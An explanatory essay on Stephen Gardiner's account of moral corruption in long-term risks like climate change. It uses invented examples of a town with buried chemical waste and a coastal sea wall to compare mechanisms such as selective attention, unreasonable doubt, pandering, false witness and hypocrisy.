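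A discount rate reduces the value of a future loss by a fixed percentage for every year of delay. A loss of £100 a century from now counts as about 76p today at a rate of five per cent, and as about £37 at one per cent. Economists have serious reasons for discounting, such as expecting later people to be richer, and they disagree in good faith about the rate. A politician who quotes the 76p without the rate is telling the truth, but his listeners cannot tell that another defensible rate would have made the loss count for nearly fifty times as much.

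Selective attention is hard to catch because someone who checks each statement will find nothing wrong. Only a person who already knows the subject will notice what is missing. An adviser can mislead a minister by choosing which topics to include in a briefing, and the minister can mislead himself by reading only the pages on cost. Gardiner describes selective attention as manipulative or self-deceptive, so he does not think it requires an intention to mislead others.

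Honest accounts leave things out too. A hydrologist who reports only on the movement of the waste is doing her job. If lack of time or expertise explains the omissions, some should weaken the case for action and others should strengthen it. Omissions are suspicious when they all favour the people who made them. Another test is how a speaker responds when someone supplies the missing fact. An honest speaker may keep her conclusion, but she will have to explain why the fact does not change it.

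### The generations missing from the commons model

Gardiner's main example of selective attention is the standard academic analysis of climate change as a tragedy of the commons among states. He calls it "a very unpleasant thought" that theorists may be open to the same corruption as politicians.

To model the problem this way, an analyst has to specify each country's interests. The usual assumption is that its government represents the interests of its citizens in perpetuity, or at least for many generations. In *Accepting Collective Responsibility for the Future*, Gardiner remarks that this assumption often goes unnoticed because nobody states it, and that once stated, it arguably fails even a "laugh test". It is not obvious that governments facing elections every few years look after the interests of people who will be born in 2200.

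The model assumes that a government counts its future citizens' losses as its own and so cannot gain by passing losses on to them. This removes the conflict between generations and leaves only the conflict between countries. Countries all suffer when they fail to cooperate, so the damage looks self-inflicted and self-interest should be enough to fix it. Gardiner thinks decision-makers actually impose most of the harm on others, including their own countries' future citizens.

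An example with invented numbers shows how much the assumption can hide. Each of 100 identical countries can make one cut in emissions at a cost of 10, and then a second at a cost of 30. Each cut prevents 500 of harm, spread evenly over all the countries, but only 25 of that 500 would have occurred within the lifetimes of people now alive.

| What each country gains | Counting all its citizens, present and future | Counting only people now alive |
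|---|---|---|
| It makes one cut alone (cost 10 or 30) | 5 | 0.25 |
| All countries make the cheap cut (cost 10 each) | 500 | 25 |
| All countries also make the dearer cut (cost 30 each) | a further 500 | a further 25 |

No government will cut alone, whether it counts only the living or future citizens too, so both columns show a commons problem. Both kinds of government would sign a treaty for the cheap cut, since 25 is more than 10, but those that count only the living would refuse the more expensive one. An analyst who assumed that these governments represented their future citizens would find the refusal puzzling, and might blame distrust between countries or a poor grasp of the science. If the governments then presented the cheap treaty as protection for future generations, it would be a shadow solution.

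The same numbers count against a point that Gardiner made in 2026. He suggested that if governments really protected their future citizens, the temptation to defect from climate agreements would shrink radically and might disappear. In the example the temptation remains, because even a perfectly far-sighted government that made the cheap cut alone would pay 10 to gain 5. Acting alone would be worthwhile only if that cut prevented more than 1,000 of harm. The commons model therefore describes a real obstacle, and Gardiner's objection is strongest against people who use it as the whole explanation.

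In his 2013 replies to critics, Gardiner discusses *Game Theory and Climate Diplomacy* (2013), in which Stephen DeCanio and Anders Fremstad tried to cover all the simple two-player games that might describe climate negotiations. They assumed that countries gain no economic or geopolitical advantage if both pollute instead of both cutting back. But a generation that enjoys cheap energy and leaves the damage to its successors does gain such an advantage, so the assumption seems to rule out buck-passing from the start. DeCanio and Fremstad concluded that the main barrier to an agreement may be that leading governments don't grasp how serious the risk is, and that a better understanding of the science is the key to overcoming this. That diagnosis would not fit governments that understood the science perfectly but cared only about people alive today.

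### Was the framing chosen because it is convenient?

Gardiner gives two reasons why the commons model is convenient for present people. First, it draws attention to international politics and scientific uncertainty, which make action look difficult, and away from duties to later generations, which call for action. Second, it leaves out the conflict between generations, so present people can see themselves as caught in a trap with everyone else, even though many of them benefit from the situation.

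Still, the model is an odd choice for someone who only wants an excuse, because anyone who accepts it has to agree that all countries would be better off under strict, enforceable limits on emissions. It mainly offers a reason to wait for other countries to move first.

Gardiner writes that the conflict between generations may have encouraged the commons model's prominence, but he does not claim to have shown that it did. There are also ordinary explanations. States are the parties at climate negotiations, so it is natural to make them the players, and the prisoner's dilemma is simple enough to teach in an hour. Gardiner himself notes that the model had become standard for regional and global environmental problems in general. Those include overfishing, where much of the cost falls on the fishing fleets themselves within years or decades, and there is much less buck-passing between generations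 to conceal. If analysts use the model just as readily there, its convenience to the present generation probably had little to do with their adopting it for the climate.

Convenience may do more to explain why the model has lasted. Even if someone first proposed the argument in good faith, analysts may have given it too little scrutiny because they welcomed it. One test is whether they have questioned the assumption about future citizens as hard as they question assumptions that would place heavier burdens on people alive today. Gardiner notes that DeCanio and Fremstad do express some disquiet about their assumption, but only indirectly and very late in the paper.

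## How do unreasonable doubt, unwarranted deference and delusion distort belief?

People can also study a long-term risk closely and still come to believe something convenient about it. In the town with the buried chemical waste, one resident shows unreasonable doubt when she says nobody has proved that the waste will reach the wells. Her neighbour shows unwarranted deference by leaving the matter to the factory's own engineer. A councillor is deluded, having convinced himself that the clay under the site will hold the chemicals back.

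### Demanding more proof

Doubt is unreasonable when a person demands more proof for an unwelcome claim than for comparable claims. This double standard is a fault even if the claim is uncertain, and one can detect it only by comparing how the same person treats different risks.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the resident pays £3,500 a year to insure a £300,000 house against a 1 per cent annual chance of fire. The premium is more than the £3,000 a year she would lose on average without insurance, but paying it is sensible because a fire would ruin her. The council now asks each household for £350 a year for ten years to remove the waste. A hydrologist estimates a 60 per cent chance that the waste will otherwise reach the wells, and contamination would cost each household then living in the town £300,000. The resident says she will pay when the experts are 95 per cent sure.

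Paying £3,500 to prevent a loss of £300,000 is worthwhile on average if the chance of the loss is above about 1.2 per cent. The resident could fairly object that the loss is sixty years away and that the removal might not work. Discounting the loss at five per cent a year raises the threshold to about 22 per cent, and giving the removal only an even chance of working doubles that to about 44 per cent, which is still below the hydrologist's 60 per cent. Without those adjustments, a threshold of 95 per cent makes sense only for someone who counts a later household's loss as about an eightieth of her own. The resident would probably be ashamed to admit to valuing it so little, but asking for proof sounds careful and has the same effect.

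A person can start from a true statement, that a hydrologist's forecast is uncertain, and conclude that the town should wait, without asking how sure anyone is that waiting is safe. If the hydrologist comes back with better data, the doubter can ask for 99 per cent certainty. In 2026 Gardiner described unreasonable doubt about basic climate science as "impervious to evidence".

The resident might answer that the 60 per cent is only one expert's opinion. Gardiner (2010), in *Ethics and climate change*, considers a similar reply about the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), whose probabilities rest mostly on expert judgement. He concedes that someone who distrusts such figures could call the climate uncertain in the economist's sense, meaning that nobody can reliably estimate the odds. But he thinks it would be bizarre to ignore a problem for that reason, since people still choose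 a career or a husband without reliable odds.

Gardiner also tries to specify when people should take precautions without knowing the odds. He borrows three conditions from John Rawls: people lack reliable probabilities, they care little for any gains beyond what caution would secure, and some possible outcomes are unacceptable. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objected that the second condition would confine the principle to trivial cases, and would exclude climate change because cutting emissions costs so much. Gardiner replied that if people could avoid catastrophe by getting their luxury goods two years later, the loss might be relatively unimportant even if it was very large in dollars. How much the loss matters is a moral judgement, and people who reject Gardiner's view are not necessarily corrupt.

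People can apply the same double standard to moral claims. Philosophers have raised sceptical questions about the value of both human beings and nature. Yet Gardiner told Conrad and colleagues that people tend to treat the questions about nature as obstacles and those about humans as academic. He asks why people have such different standards for when scepticism is relevant, though he does not object to the scepticism itself. He suspects that the answer is often moral corruption in the case of future generations and animals, because doubting their claims makes life less demanding for people alive now.

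In the 1992 UN climate convention, governments agreed that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone precautions against threats of serious or irreversible damage. Some uncertainty still gives governments an understandable reason to hesitate. Gardiner noted in 2006 that, because data on national impacts were poor, some countries wondered whether warming might even benefit them. Politicians and companies are much harder to defend when they promote doubts about the basic science while knowing that the evidence does not support those doubts.

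The resident may have an innocent reason for her doubt and no intention of deceiving anyone. Gardiner pointed out that the social effects of acting on climate change look large and concrete, while those of inaction seem vague, so people who are uncertain tend to carry on as before. An honest sceptic may also want to wait because a cheap test next spring would settle the question.

Malcolm Bull's *What is the rational response?*, in the London Review of Books, offers a stronger defence of the sceptics. He thinks they are right to find the climate debate odd, because public policy rarely deals with possibilities so remote and uncertain, and governments act tentatively when it does. Climate campaigners instead treat the uncertainty and the long delay as reasons to act decisively. Bull's point matters because the charge of a double standard depends on which claims count as comparable. The resident's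 demand looks absurd compared with fire insurance but may look ordinary compared with her town's other sixty-year plans. Still, past practice is a poor guide if governments have neglected other distant risks for the same selfish reasons, as Gardiner believes they have with nuclear waste and soil erosion.

A better test is whether she is equally strict about claims she likes. Suppose she rejects the hydrologist's forecast as guesswork but accepts a consultant's forecast that the new tax will depress house prices for thirty years. Her standard then depends on the conclusion. Gardiner mentions distinguished economists who think that nobody can project costs and benefits precisely over a century or more. Someone who dismisses climate models for looking too far ahead should therefore be at least as wary of century-long estimates of what climate policy will cost. The resident could also say now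 what evidence would satisfy her. If she keeps to that when the evidence arrives, her doubt was probably honest.

### Leaving it to the experts

Unwarranted deference means leaving a judgement to people whose competence or independence does not justify it. It is an addition to Gardiner's list, which omits it in both the 2006 and 2026 versions. It belongs there because someone who trusts the wrong adviser can escape a moral demand as easily as someone who trusts nobody. She can accept that the danger is real and that somebody ought to act, but no longer see the decision as hers. In the terms Gardiner took from Kant, she has changed the status of the moral claim.

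Gardiner came close to the idea in *Ethics and Global Climate Change* (2004), a survey of the field. Very few moral philosophers had written about climate change by then, and he attributed this to the number of disciplines involved. Learning enough science, economics and law takes a long time, and the mixture makes it "tempting to assume" that the problem is for others to resolve. He thought this had contributed to the malaise in the wider community as well as in philosophy. He urged philosophers not to defer to experts in other fields, but did not accuse those who did of corruption.

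Most deference is reasonable. Nobody in the town can check every claim about groundwater, and a resident who tried would end up with less accurate beliefs than one who trusted a good hydrologist. Before relying on an expert, people can look for signs that the expert is trustworthy.

- **Competence.** The expert should know about the question at hand. A chemist may know how poisonous the waste is and have no idea how fast it moves.
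- **Independence.** The expert should not gain from one answer. The factory's engineer would be putting his employer's money at risk if he recommended removal.
- **A track record.** Nobody has one for forecasts of the next sixty years, but the hydrologist can show how well she predicted the movement of the waste over the last ten.
- **Agreement among experts.** Agreement means most when the experts worked separately. If five independent experts are each right 80 per cent of the time, a majority of them will be right about 94 per cent of the time. If all five used the same computer model, they may be no more reliable than one.

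The IPCC meets most of these conditions. Gardiner's 2004 survey noted that the panel's main results had stayed fairly consistent across its 1990, 1995 and 2001 reports. The US National Academy of Sciences reviewed the issue in 2001 at the Bush administration's request and generally agreed with the IPCC. The panel's independence is complicated, however, because governments nominate its scientists and approve its summary for policymakers line by line. Some critics complained that this process toughened the language of the 2001 summary, while others thought the need for consensus weakened such summaries. Governments do not edit the full scientific reports in this way, so anyone worried about political influence has reason to rely on those instead.

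The neighbour who trusts the factory's engineer makes an innocent mistake if she doesn't know who pays him or has no time to find out. Her deference is corrupt if she chose him because she welcomed his answer, even if she didn't do so deliberately. John Dashwood relied in this way on his wife, who was defending her own household's money. If the engineer changed his mind and recommended removing the waste at once, and the neighbour then decided that engineers are often wrong, that would show she had never really deferred to him.

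### From facts to values

Even a competent and independent expert can be the wrong person to decide whether a risk is acceptable. Suppose the hydrologist reports a 60 per cent chance of contamination and adds that this is an acceptable risk. Her training qualifies her to estimate the probability, but calling it "acceptable" is a moral judgement about what the town may impose on people who will live there later. A councillor who simply accepts both claims has deferred to her on that judgement, perhaps without noticing.

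The discount rate is a more important example, because the choice of rate can look technical. In his 2010 paper Gardiner argued that many of the reasons offered for discounting are ethical. Even the argument that later people will be richer assumes that richer people should pay more. Another reason is that present people are entitled to protect themselves from excessive demands by future people. An economist may be the best judge of whether incomes will grow, but has no special authority on how much a generation may keep for itself. The IPCC has been more modest than some of the people who rely on it, stating that science can supply evidence on what counts as dangerous interference with the climate, but that decisions about it "are value judgments".

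Philosophers disagree about whether people should ever defer on moral questions. Knutzen's *Deference and Ideals of Practical Agency* sets out the two best-known positions. Alison Hills argues that normal adults have strong reasons not to trust moral testimony or defer to moral experts, though she allows that there are probably exceptions. David Enoch argues that people have a duty to reduce their risk of doing wrong, so it can be reckless not to defer to someone who is more likely to judge correctly.

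Knutzen thinks each side is partly right. He compares learning from a friend that there are arctic foxes in Kamchatka with learning from the same friend that hunting them to extinction would be wrong. He thinks it is fine to believe the fact for twenty years only because the friend said so, but he finds it disappointing if someone still holds the moral belief on that basis alone after that long, because people should come to understand and own their moral beliefs. So he finds it worse to keep a moral belief on trust than to acquire it that way. He also allows that people sometimes have to act before they can think a question through, or have more important uses for their time.

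On this view, a council that had to vote tonight could reasonably adopt an ethicist's advice. But the town has known about the waste for some time and will go on making decisions about it for years, so urgency is a poor excuse for never thinking about what the town owes later residents. People have similarly had decades to think about climate change.

Enoch's argument also raises a difficulty for Gardiner's account, because a generation whose interests distort its moral judgement might do better to defer to someone with nothing to gain. But the same interests will influence whom it chooses. A generation that wants permission to do nothing can easily find an adviser who will give it, and may even think it is being humble.

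### How can people deceive themselves?

Delusion, as a form of moral corruption, means holding a false and comforting belief against the available evidence. It isn't a psychiatric diagnosis, and not every false belief counts. If a surveyor's map wrongly shows solid clay under the factory, a resident who relies on it is mistaken but not deluded, because she would believe the map just as readily if it showed gravel.

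In wishful thinking, a desire takes the place of evidence. The councillor hopes for clay and, with no evidence either way, assumes it is there. He may willingly give up the belief if a soil sample proves him wrong. Self-deception goes further, because the person has already seen good evidence against the belief and has to get around it. Suppose the councillor has read the hydrologist's report of cracks in the clay, and a year later sincerely tells people the clay will hold.

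This is puzzling if self-deception works like deceiving someone else. A liar knows a truth that his victim does not, so if the councillor is both liar and victim, he must believe both that the clay is cracked and that it is sound. He must also carry out a plan to mislead himself without noticing it, because deception rarely works on someone who knows how it is being done.

One solution is to divide the mind, so that one part of the councillor knows about the cracks and hides them from the rest. This preserves the comparison with lying, but one part of him then has to manage the deception, rather like a second person. A simpler solution is to drop the comparison and suppose that the councillor never decides to deceive himself. He finds the section on cracks upsetting and reads it quickly. He asks a geologist how well clay usually holds chemicals, but not how well cracked clay does. He remembers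 an encouraging sample and questions how the others were taken. When the evidence seems to favour the clay, he stops looking. People do each of these things all the time, and none of them requires him to hold two contradictory beliefs.

Gardiner's account of moral corruption needs only the simpler solution, because people can scrutinize a convenient argument less closely without intending to. Psychologists have tested this pattern in experiments on motivated reasoning. But that solution may leave out a familiar feature of self-deception, which is that people often seem to know which evidence to avoid.

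This avoidance is also the best evidence for distinguishing self-deception from an honest mistake. A councillor who was merely wrong about the clay would welcome a £200 test because he would expect it to prove him right, whereas a self-deceived one would be more likely to think it unnecessary. It would also be suspicious if a councillor told everyone the wells were safe but privately advised his daughter not to buy a house in the town.

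### A dangerous illusion

Gardiner's main example of a collective delusion is the belief that a weak agreement is making serious progress. He titled a 2004 article *The Global Warming Tragedy and the Dangerous Illusion of the Kyoto Protocol*. In 2001, after the United States withdrew from the 1997 protocol, 178 countries agreed to go ahead with it. Margot Wallström, the European Union's environment commissioner, said that the negotiators could now "look our children in the eye" and be proud.

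Gardiner thought they should be wary of doing so. At best, he argued, Kyoto was a cautious policy for people who would be alive for another twenty to forty years. At worst, it was a sham that achieved nothing except a "comfortable illusion" of progress. He thought this illusion was itself a substantial obstacle. People who believe that their governments have the problem in hand have less reason to demand action than people who know that nothing is being done. Unlike a complacent person, who does not ask whether the effort is enough, someone under this illusion may have asked and accepted a false answer.

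By 2008 there was plenty of evidence against the belief that Kyoto had succeeded. Developed countries had promised to cut their emissions by an average of 5 per cent from 1990 levels by 2008–2012, but global emissions had risen substantially. That year Yvo de Boer, who ran the UN climate secretariat, said that Kyoto had not worked in terms of emission reductions. People who celebrated in 2001 could have been honest optimists, but those who still believed in Kyoto's success after such admissions had less excuse.

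Some people supported the Kyoto treaty without any illusions about it. The climate scientist John Schellnhuber called it a "miserable precursor" of the system the world needed, and said nobody had expected it to be more. Someone who backed it as a small first step held a true belief about it, even if the next step never came. A politician who praised the treaty while knowing it was weak was not deluded either, though she may have helped to delude her audience.

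In 2026 Gardiner suggested that limited gains can sustain an illusion of progress. Like "a piece of cheese on a string", they keep people who care about the climate engaged in the official process and distract them from what is happening elsewhere. Whether the Paris Agreement works this way is disputed, since its defenders can point to lower projections of future emissions. But even where there is some progress, people are under an illusion if they believe there is far more than there is.

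### Opposite mistakes and the same vote

Unreasonable doubt and unwarranted deference are opposite mistakes about experts. The resident trusts the hydrologist too little, and her neighbour trusts the engineer too much. They would disagree about the science, but neither spends the £3,500.

Suppose the council has nine members. Three think the hydrologist has not proved her case. Three accept her forecast but leave the matter to the engineer, who says the factory can build a barrier later if it has to. The other three want to remove the waste now. Six of the nine believe the waste threatens the wells, yet the council votes six to three against removal. The doubters and the deferrers disagree about whether the danger is real, but they do not need to settle this because both groups vote against removal.

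One person can also make both mistakes at once. She can question every figure in the hydrologist's forecast and then accept the engineer's word that a barrier would work. Someone who heard only half of what she said might admire her, mistaking excessive doubt for rigour or excessive deference for humility. Kidd (2023), in *From Vices to Corruption to Misanthropy*, argues that a society can make its members worse by presenting vices as virtues, which stops them from noticing their own faults.

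This makes the two faults hard to correct together. Residents who are told to trust the experts may accept the hydrologist's opinion on what risk is acceptable as well as her forecast. If they are told to think for themselves, they may decide the moral question themselves but start doubting the forecast again. They need advice to rely on the hydrologist for how likely the waste is to reach the wells, but to decide for themselves what they owe the people who will drink from those wells.

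## How do pandering, false witness and hypocrisy work, and how do all the mechanisms differ?

Pandering, false witness and hypocrisy all involve dealing with an audience. The six councillors who voted to leave the waste in the ground now have to explain their decision to the town. Even if they reached it honestly, they can still mislead people about it or take credit for a concern they do not act on.

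### Pandering

At a public meeting, the mayor can see that residents are worried about the wells but dread the tax even more. He tells them that their water is among the cleanest in the country and that the council will always put their children first. His remark about the water is true, and will probably stay true for another sixty years, but he is still pandering because he is telling residents what they want to hear to win their favour.

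Pandering needs an audience that wants reassurance. Gardiner opened his 2006 paper with a quotation from the columnist Robert Samuelson about a "quiet clamor for hypocrisy and deception", which politicians satisfy with schemes that offer something for nothing. Samuelson was writing about Social Security, the American state pension, which also lets one generation leave bills for another. *Spare Us the Truth*, a New York Sun opinion column on the same subject, describes one such scheme. The Bush administration wanted to borrow the money for new "personal" pension accounts, and voters notice borrowing much less than they notice a tax. The column calls this "mass deception" but adds that the public encourages it by preferring to be deceived.

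If the public wants to be deceived, it shares responsibility for the deception. If a candidate who says the yearly inspection is enough easily beats one who proposes the £350 levy, the voters have rewarded pandering, and nobody will propose a levy again for years. But the voters are not all equally to blame. Someone who read the hydrologist's report and voted for comfort anyway is an accomplice, while someone who had no way of knowing that an inspection can only find the chemicals once they have reached the wells is closer to a victim.

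Pandering is especially safe for politicians when the risk is long-term. Voters who accept a painless promise about their own pensions may still be alive when the money runs out, and can punish the party that made the promise. But most of the residents who applaud the mayor will be dead before anyone drinks contaminated water.

A politician can do what voters want without pandering. A mayor would respect his voters without flattering them if he said he favored removing the waste, explained how leaving it might harm later residents, and then followed the town's vote.

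In his 2026 paper, Gardiner singles out pandering and treats shadow solutions as a form of it. Leaders who adopt a shadow solution give the powerful the policy they want and give everyone else a flattering description of it.

He also worries about "unholy alliances", in which affluent people offer poorer contemporaries a share of the short-term gains from fossil fuels in return for their support. He suggests this tentatively, and such an alliance is hard to distinguish from a fair demand. One of his examples is India's 2015 climate plan, which stressed that the country used energy equivalent to 0.6 tonnes of oil per person a year, against a world average of 1.88. A government that cites those figures may be pandering to voters who want cheap coal, but the figures also reflect real poverty.

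### False witness

The name "false witness" recalls the biblical commandment against false testimony about one's neighbour, which concerns testimony that harms a particular person. As a form of moral corruption, false witness can mean misreporting the facts or other people's views and conduct.

The town's newsletter does both. It reports that the hydrologist found no danger, when she gave a 60 per cent chance of contamination. It also says campaigners want to shut the factory, when they have only asked the council to dig up what lies beneath it. Misrepresenting opponents can do more damage than misreporting a number, because readers who never meet the campaigners will reject a proposal nobody made and think they have considered the real one.

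Lamb, Mattioli and colleagues (2020), in *Discourses of climate delay*, quote an official of the Massachusetts Petroleum Council who warned of starvation if fossil fuel use ended "tomorrow", because tractors would run out of fuel. He may well be right, but hardly anyone proposes ending it that quickly. When the warning is used as a reply to people who want an orderly transition over decades, it attributes to them a plan they do not have.

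It seems better to judge false witness by how much care the audience was entitled to expect than by whether the speaker knew her statement was false. Suppose the newsletter's editor never opened the hydrologist's report and took the mayor's word for its contents. Readers assume that someone at the newsletter has read the report, so she is at fault for vouching for it, even though she didn't lie. Requiring knowledge would excuse her, along with anyone who takes care not to find out. But if every false statement counted, the term would mean no more than error, and it would cover an honest hydrologist who misjudges how fast the waste is moving.

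Gardiner's 2026 paper discusses a harder case. In 2023, the UN climate body said in its first official stocktake of progress that the Paris Agreement had "driven near-universal climate action". It cited projections of warming by 2100, which fell from 3.7–4.8°C in 2010 to 2.4–2.6°C in 2022. Gardiner objects that this does not show that the agreement caused the fall. He adds that in 2019 the UN Environment Programme found that emissions were roughly what forecasters had expected with no new policies since 2005.

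Both sets of figures could be right, since one describes past emissions and the other expectations for the end of the century. But "driven" is a claim about causes, which the projections alone do not support. Officials also admit in the stocktake's second part that countries are falling short, which is evidence that they did not intend to deceive. Most likely, they judged their own work too generously and did not check the flattering part carefully enough.

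### Hypocrisy

Suppose the mayor signs a pledge to leave the town's grandchildren clean water, wins praise for it, and then votes against the levy. Most people would call him a hypocrite, but philosophers disagree about why.

The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2020) describes two traditions of thinking about hypocrisy. The older one connects it with pretence, as does the word's Greek root, which meant acting on stage. On this view, the mayor is a hypocrite only if the pledge was a pretence. The second tradition connects it with making exceptions for oneself, which a person can do without pretending.

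A related approach starts from inconsistency. According to Bloomfield's *The Character of the Hypocrite*, the philosopher Dan Turner looked for mismatches between a person's statements, between her actions, or between the two. This definition covers the mayor, but it also covers tired parents who feign interest in their children's games. *Hypocrisy is Vicious, Value-Expressing Inconsistency* therefore adds the two conditions in its title. Bloomfield requires that the person use a double standard to gain a wrongful advantage. He contrasts an agnostic politician who fakes religious faith to win votes with Jews who feigned Christian belief to survive the Spanish Inquisition. Both fake belief, but only the politician takes unfair advantage of anyone.

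The mayor may also have deceived himself into thinking that the yearly inspection fulfils his pledge. Daniel Statman argued that self-deception often leads to hypocrisy, and that such hypocrisy cannot be intentional because nobody deceives himself on purpose. Bloomfield agrees, but thinks people are usually still to blame for it, as they are for negligence, because most adults can notice their own glaring double standards if they try.

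Other philosophers focus on blame. If the mayor denounces the next town for leaving waste in its quarry, people there will ask what right he has to criticize them. Many philosophers think that hypocrites lose their standing to blame others for the same fault, a principle that *The Commitment Account of Hypocrisy* calls the Nonhypocrisy Condition. Bloomfield replies that hypocrisy must involve more than this, since the politician who fakes his faith blames nobody. Upadhyaya (2023), in *The Good and the Wrong of Hypocritical Blaming*, observes that even hypocritical blame can seem better than silence. The waste in the quarry threatens the next town's wells whoever points it out, but the mayor's hypocrisy becomes a distraction from that danger if people there spend the whole evening discussing his record.

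These accounts all describe people who get credit for a commitment they don't keep, and this shared element is the useful one for long-term risks. It can be present whether they are pretending or have fooled themselves. It also helps to distinguish hypocrisy from three things that look like it.

Weakness of will is the closest to hypocrisy. Perhaps the mayor intended to vote for the levy but lost his nerve in front of an angry crowd. Some philosophers deny that weakness of will can amount to hypocrisy, while Bloomfield thinks it can. Much seems to depend on whether the mayor then admits that he broke his pledge or goes on accepting praise for it, which would make him a hypocrite as well as weak.

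A councillor who supported removing the waste but opposes it after reading a new study is not a hypocrite for changing her mind, provided she says so openly and stops claiming credit for her old position. But it would be suspicious if her views on the waste changed whenever her tax bill did.

A resident who votes for the levy but sends the council no money of her own when the vote fails is being consistent. In a town of 10,000 households, her £3,500 would pay for one ten-thousandth of the work. She supports a rule that would bind everyone, and never said that each household ought to pay alone. A government that favours a binding treaty but will not cut its emissions unilaterally can be just as consistent.

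This defence fails if the government praises strong rules in public and weakens them in the negotiations. Gardiner recounts that during the drafting of the Paris Agreement, "commitments" became "contributions", and a late change replaced "shall" with "should" in the passage on what developed countries would do. The French organisers called the late change a typographical error, and one African representative said that nobody believed that. A government could still have an honest reason for weakening the rules, such as a legislature that would reject anything stronger, but it would then have to stop describing the result as the strong agreement it had wanted.

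Governments can also practise hypocrisy together. Gardiner quotes the political scientists Robert Keohane and David Victor, who argue that making general promises without being willing to pay for them leads to "organized hypocrisy". Keohane and Michael Oppenheimer described a possible outcome in which poor countries pretend to fight climate change and rich countries pretend to pay them for it. No government would be keen to expose another, because each would rely on the others not to look closely.

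### Looking the children in the eye

Margot Wallström made her remark about looking our children in the eye in July 2001, after negotiators in Bonn had rescued the Kyoto Protocol. According to UN News' *COP21* (2015), Ban Ki-moon, then the UN secretary-general, told delegates in Paris in December 2015 that they could "look into the eyes of our children and grandchildren" and say they had joined hands to leave them "a more habitable world".

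Gardiner finds the similarity eerie. It proves little by itself, because politicians often invoke children in speeches. What the two speakers had reason to know matters more. In 2001, Centre for Science and Environment's *Rescued or Doomed* reported that the Bonn deal had weakened an already weak target. By 2015, Ban could also see that Kyoto had failed. Just before the Paris meeting, mainstream analyses suggested that countries' pledges would hold warming to between 2.6 and 3.6°C, well above the 2°C limit the agreement would adopt.

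Each way of reading the two claims implies a different mechanism:

- **The speakers knew, or should have checked, that the agreement would achieve much less than they suggested.** This would be false witness. For Ban, the charge depends on what "more habitable" meant. Without the pledges, projections ran to 4–5°C, so the agreement promised a more habitable world than having no agreement at all. It did not promise a more habitable world than the one his listeners already lived in.
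- **They sincerely believed that the problem was now in hand.** This would be delusion if they had seen good evidence against it. The charge is harder to make against Wallström, since nobody had yet seen Kyoto fail.
- **They wanted to please tired delegates and a worried public.** This would be pandering. The French president, François Hollande, also told the delegates in Paris that they could be proud to stand before their children and grandchildren.
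- **They claimed moral credit for sacrifices that their governments were not making.** This would be hypocrisy. Gardiner notes that the European Union was always likely to meet its Kyoto target because Germany and Britain had cut their emissions in the early 1990s. Ban had no national emissions to cut, so the charge would apply to the governments he praised more than to him.
- **They were celebrating a first step and expected others to follow.** This reading implies no corruption at all.

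The innocent reading fits Wallström fairly well. edie's *Bonn delegates reach agreement on Kyoto Protocol* quotes her as saying that the EU had "made considerable concessions" and that these were worth making. Someone who wanted to hide the deal's weakness would probably not have mentioned them. Olivier Deleuze, a Belgian minister, was franker, saying he could name at least ten shortcomings but preferred an imperfect living agreement to a perfect one that did not exist. His remark shows that a politician could defend Kyoto without exaggerating.

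Ban also cautioned delegates that "the work starts tomorrow". But in UN News's account of the speech, he named the temperature goals and the five-yearly reviews without mentioning that the pledges fell well short of the goals. Most listeners would have needed to know that before deciding whether to feel proud. Selective attention and pandering therefore seem the best-supported charges against him, because neither requires a claim about what he privately believed. Even so, a speech at the end of two weeks of negotiations is weak evidence of anyone's character. Gardiner himself quotes Elisa Morgera, the UN special rapporteur on climate change, who thinks some of the resistance to reform may come from good-faith negotiators who still believe in gradual progress.

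### The nine mechanisms compared

A single speech can involve several mechanisms, so it helps to set them side by side.

| Mechanism | What it distorts | Whom it misleads | Does the person have to be aware of it? | What would correct it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distraction | Attention | Oneself, others or both | No | A fixed date for returning to the risk |
| Complacency | Attention, and then belief | Oneself, and people who rely on one's judgement | No | Saying beforehand what result would show that the effort is too small |
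| Selective attention | Attention | Oneself, others or both | No | Someone who knows the subject and supplies what is missing |
| Unreasonable doubt | Belief | Oneself, or others if one promotes the doubt | No | Holding welcome claims to the same standard |
| Unwarranted deference | Belief | Oneself | No | Checking the adviser's competence and interests, and deciding the moral question oneself |
| Delusion | Belief | Oneself first, then anyone one persuades | No; full awareness would end it | A test whose result one agrees in advance to accept |
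| Pandering | Speech | An audience that may be willing | One must aim to please, but may believe every word | Comparing what the speaker tells different audiences |
| False witness | Speech | The audience | No, if one failed to take reasonable care | Publishing the original evidence, and letting opponents state their own views |
| Hypocrisy | Conduct, compared with what one professes | Whoever gives the credit, and sometimes oneself | No | Checking the promise against votes, budgets and actions |

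None of the nine mechanisms requires a deliberate lie, so exposing liars would leave much of the problem in place. A remedy for one mechanism may also do nothing about another. For example, publishing the hydrologist's report would correct the newsletter, but it would not help if the audience had already read the report and still preferred the mayor's speech.

### How an agency arrives at a shadow solution

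The mechanisms can also work in sequence, with different people responsible for different steps. Take the case of a hypothetical coastal agency whose sea wall protects 200,000 people. Storm waves will start coming over the wall in about fifteen years, and its foundations will give way in about seventy. The agency could rebuild the whole wall now for £4 billion, which would solve both problems, or add to the top of the existing wall for £400 million. Adding to the top would keep the waves out, but the extra weight would make the foundations fail in about forty years, and rebuilding by then would cost £6 billion.

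The engineers deliver their report in the same month that a storm wrecks a harbour, and the board spends its next three meetings on the harbour (distraction). When a member finally asks about the wall, the chief executive replies that divers inspect it every year, and nobody asks what the agency would do if the divers found a crack (complacency). A later briefing for the board details the cost of rebuilding and the disruption to residents, but covers nothing after year thirty (selective attention).

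One member says the forecast for the foundations is too speculative to justify spending billions, though he accepts a forecast of house prices for the same district (unreasonable doubt). The board asks the contractor who would raise the wall whether thirty years is a reasonable planning period, and he assures them it is (unwarranted deference). The board votes for the cheaper scheme. Within a year or two, most of the senior staff sincerely believe the higher wall is as good as a new one, although the engineers' warning about its weight is still in the files (delusion).

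The minister panders by telling residents at the opening of the work that their homes are safe for generations, which is what they came to hear. A press release states that the engineers recommended the scheme and that its critics want to evacuate the district. This is false witness, because both the engineers and the critics had recommended rebuilding. The agency is then hypocritical when it signs a charter on the rights of future generations, accepts an award for it, and cuts the budget for studying the foundations.

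The result is a shadow solution. People now in the district get several decades of protection for a tenth of the price, while a later generation gets a shorter deadline and a larger bill. Yet the minister may have believed her speech, because the briefing she relied on did not cover the period after year thirty. Earlier failures of attention allowed later speakers to mislead people while believing what they said, so an inquiry that looked only for liars might find only a press officer.

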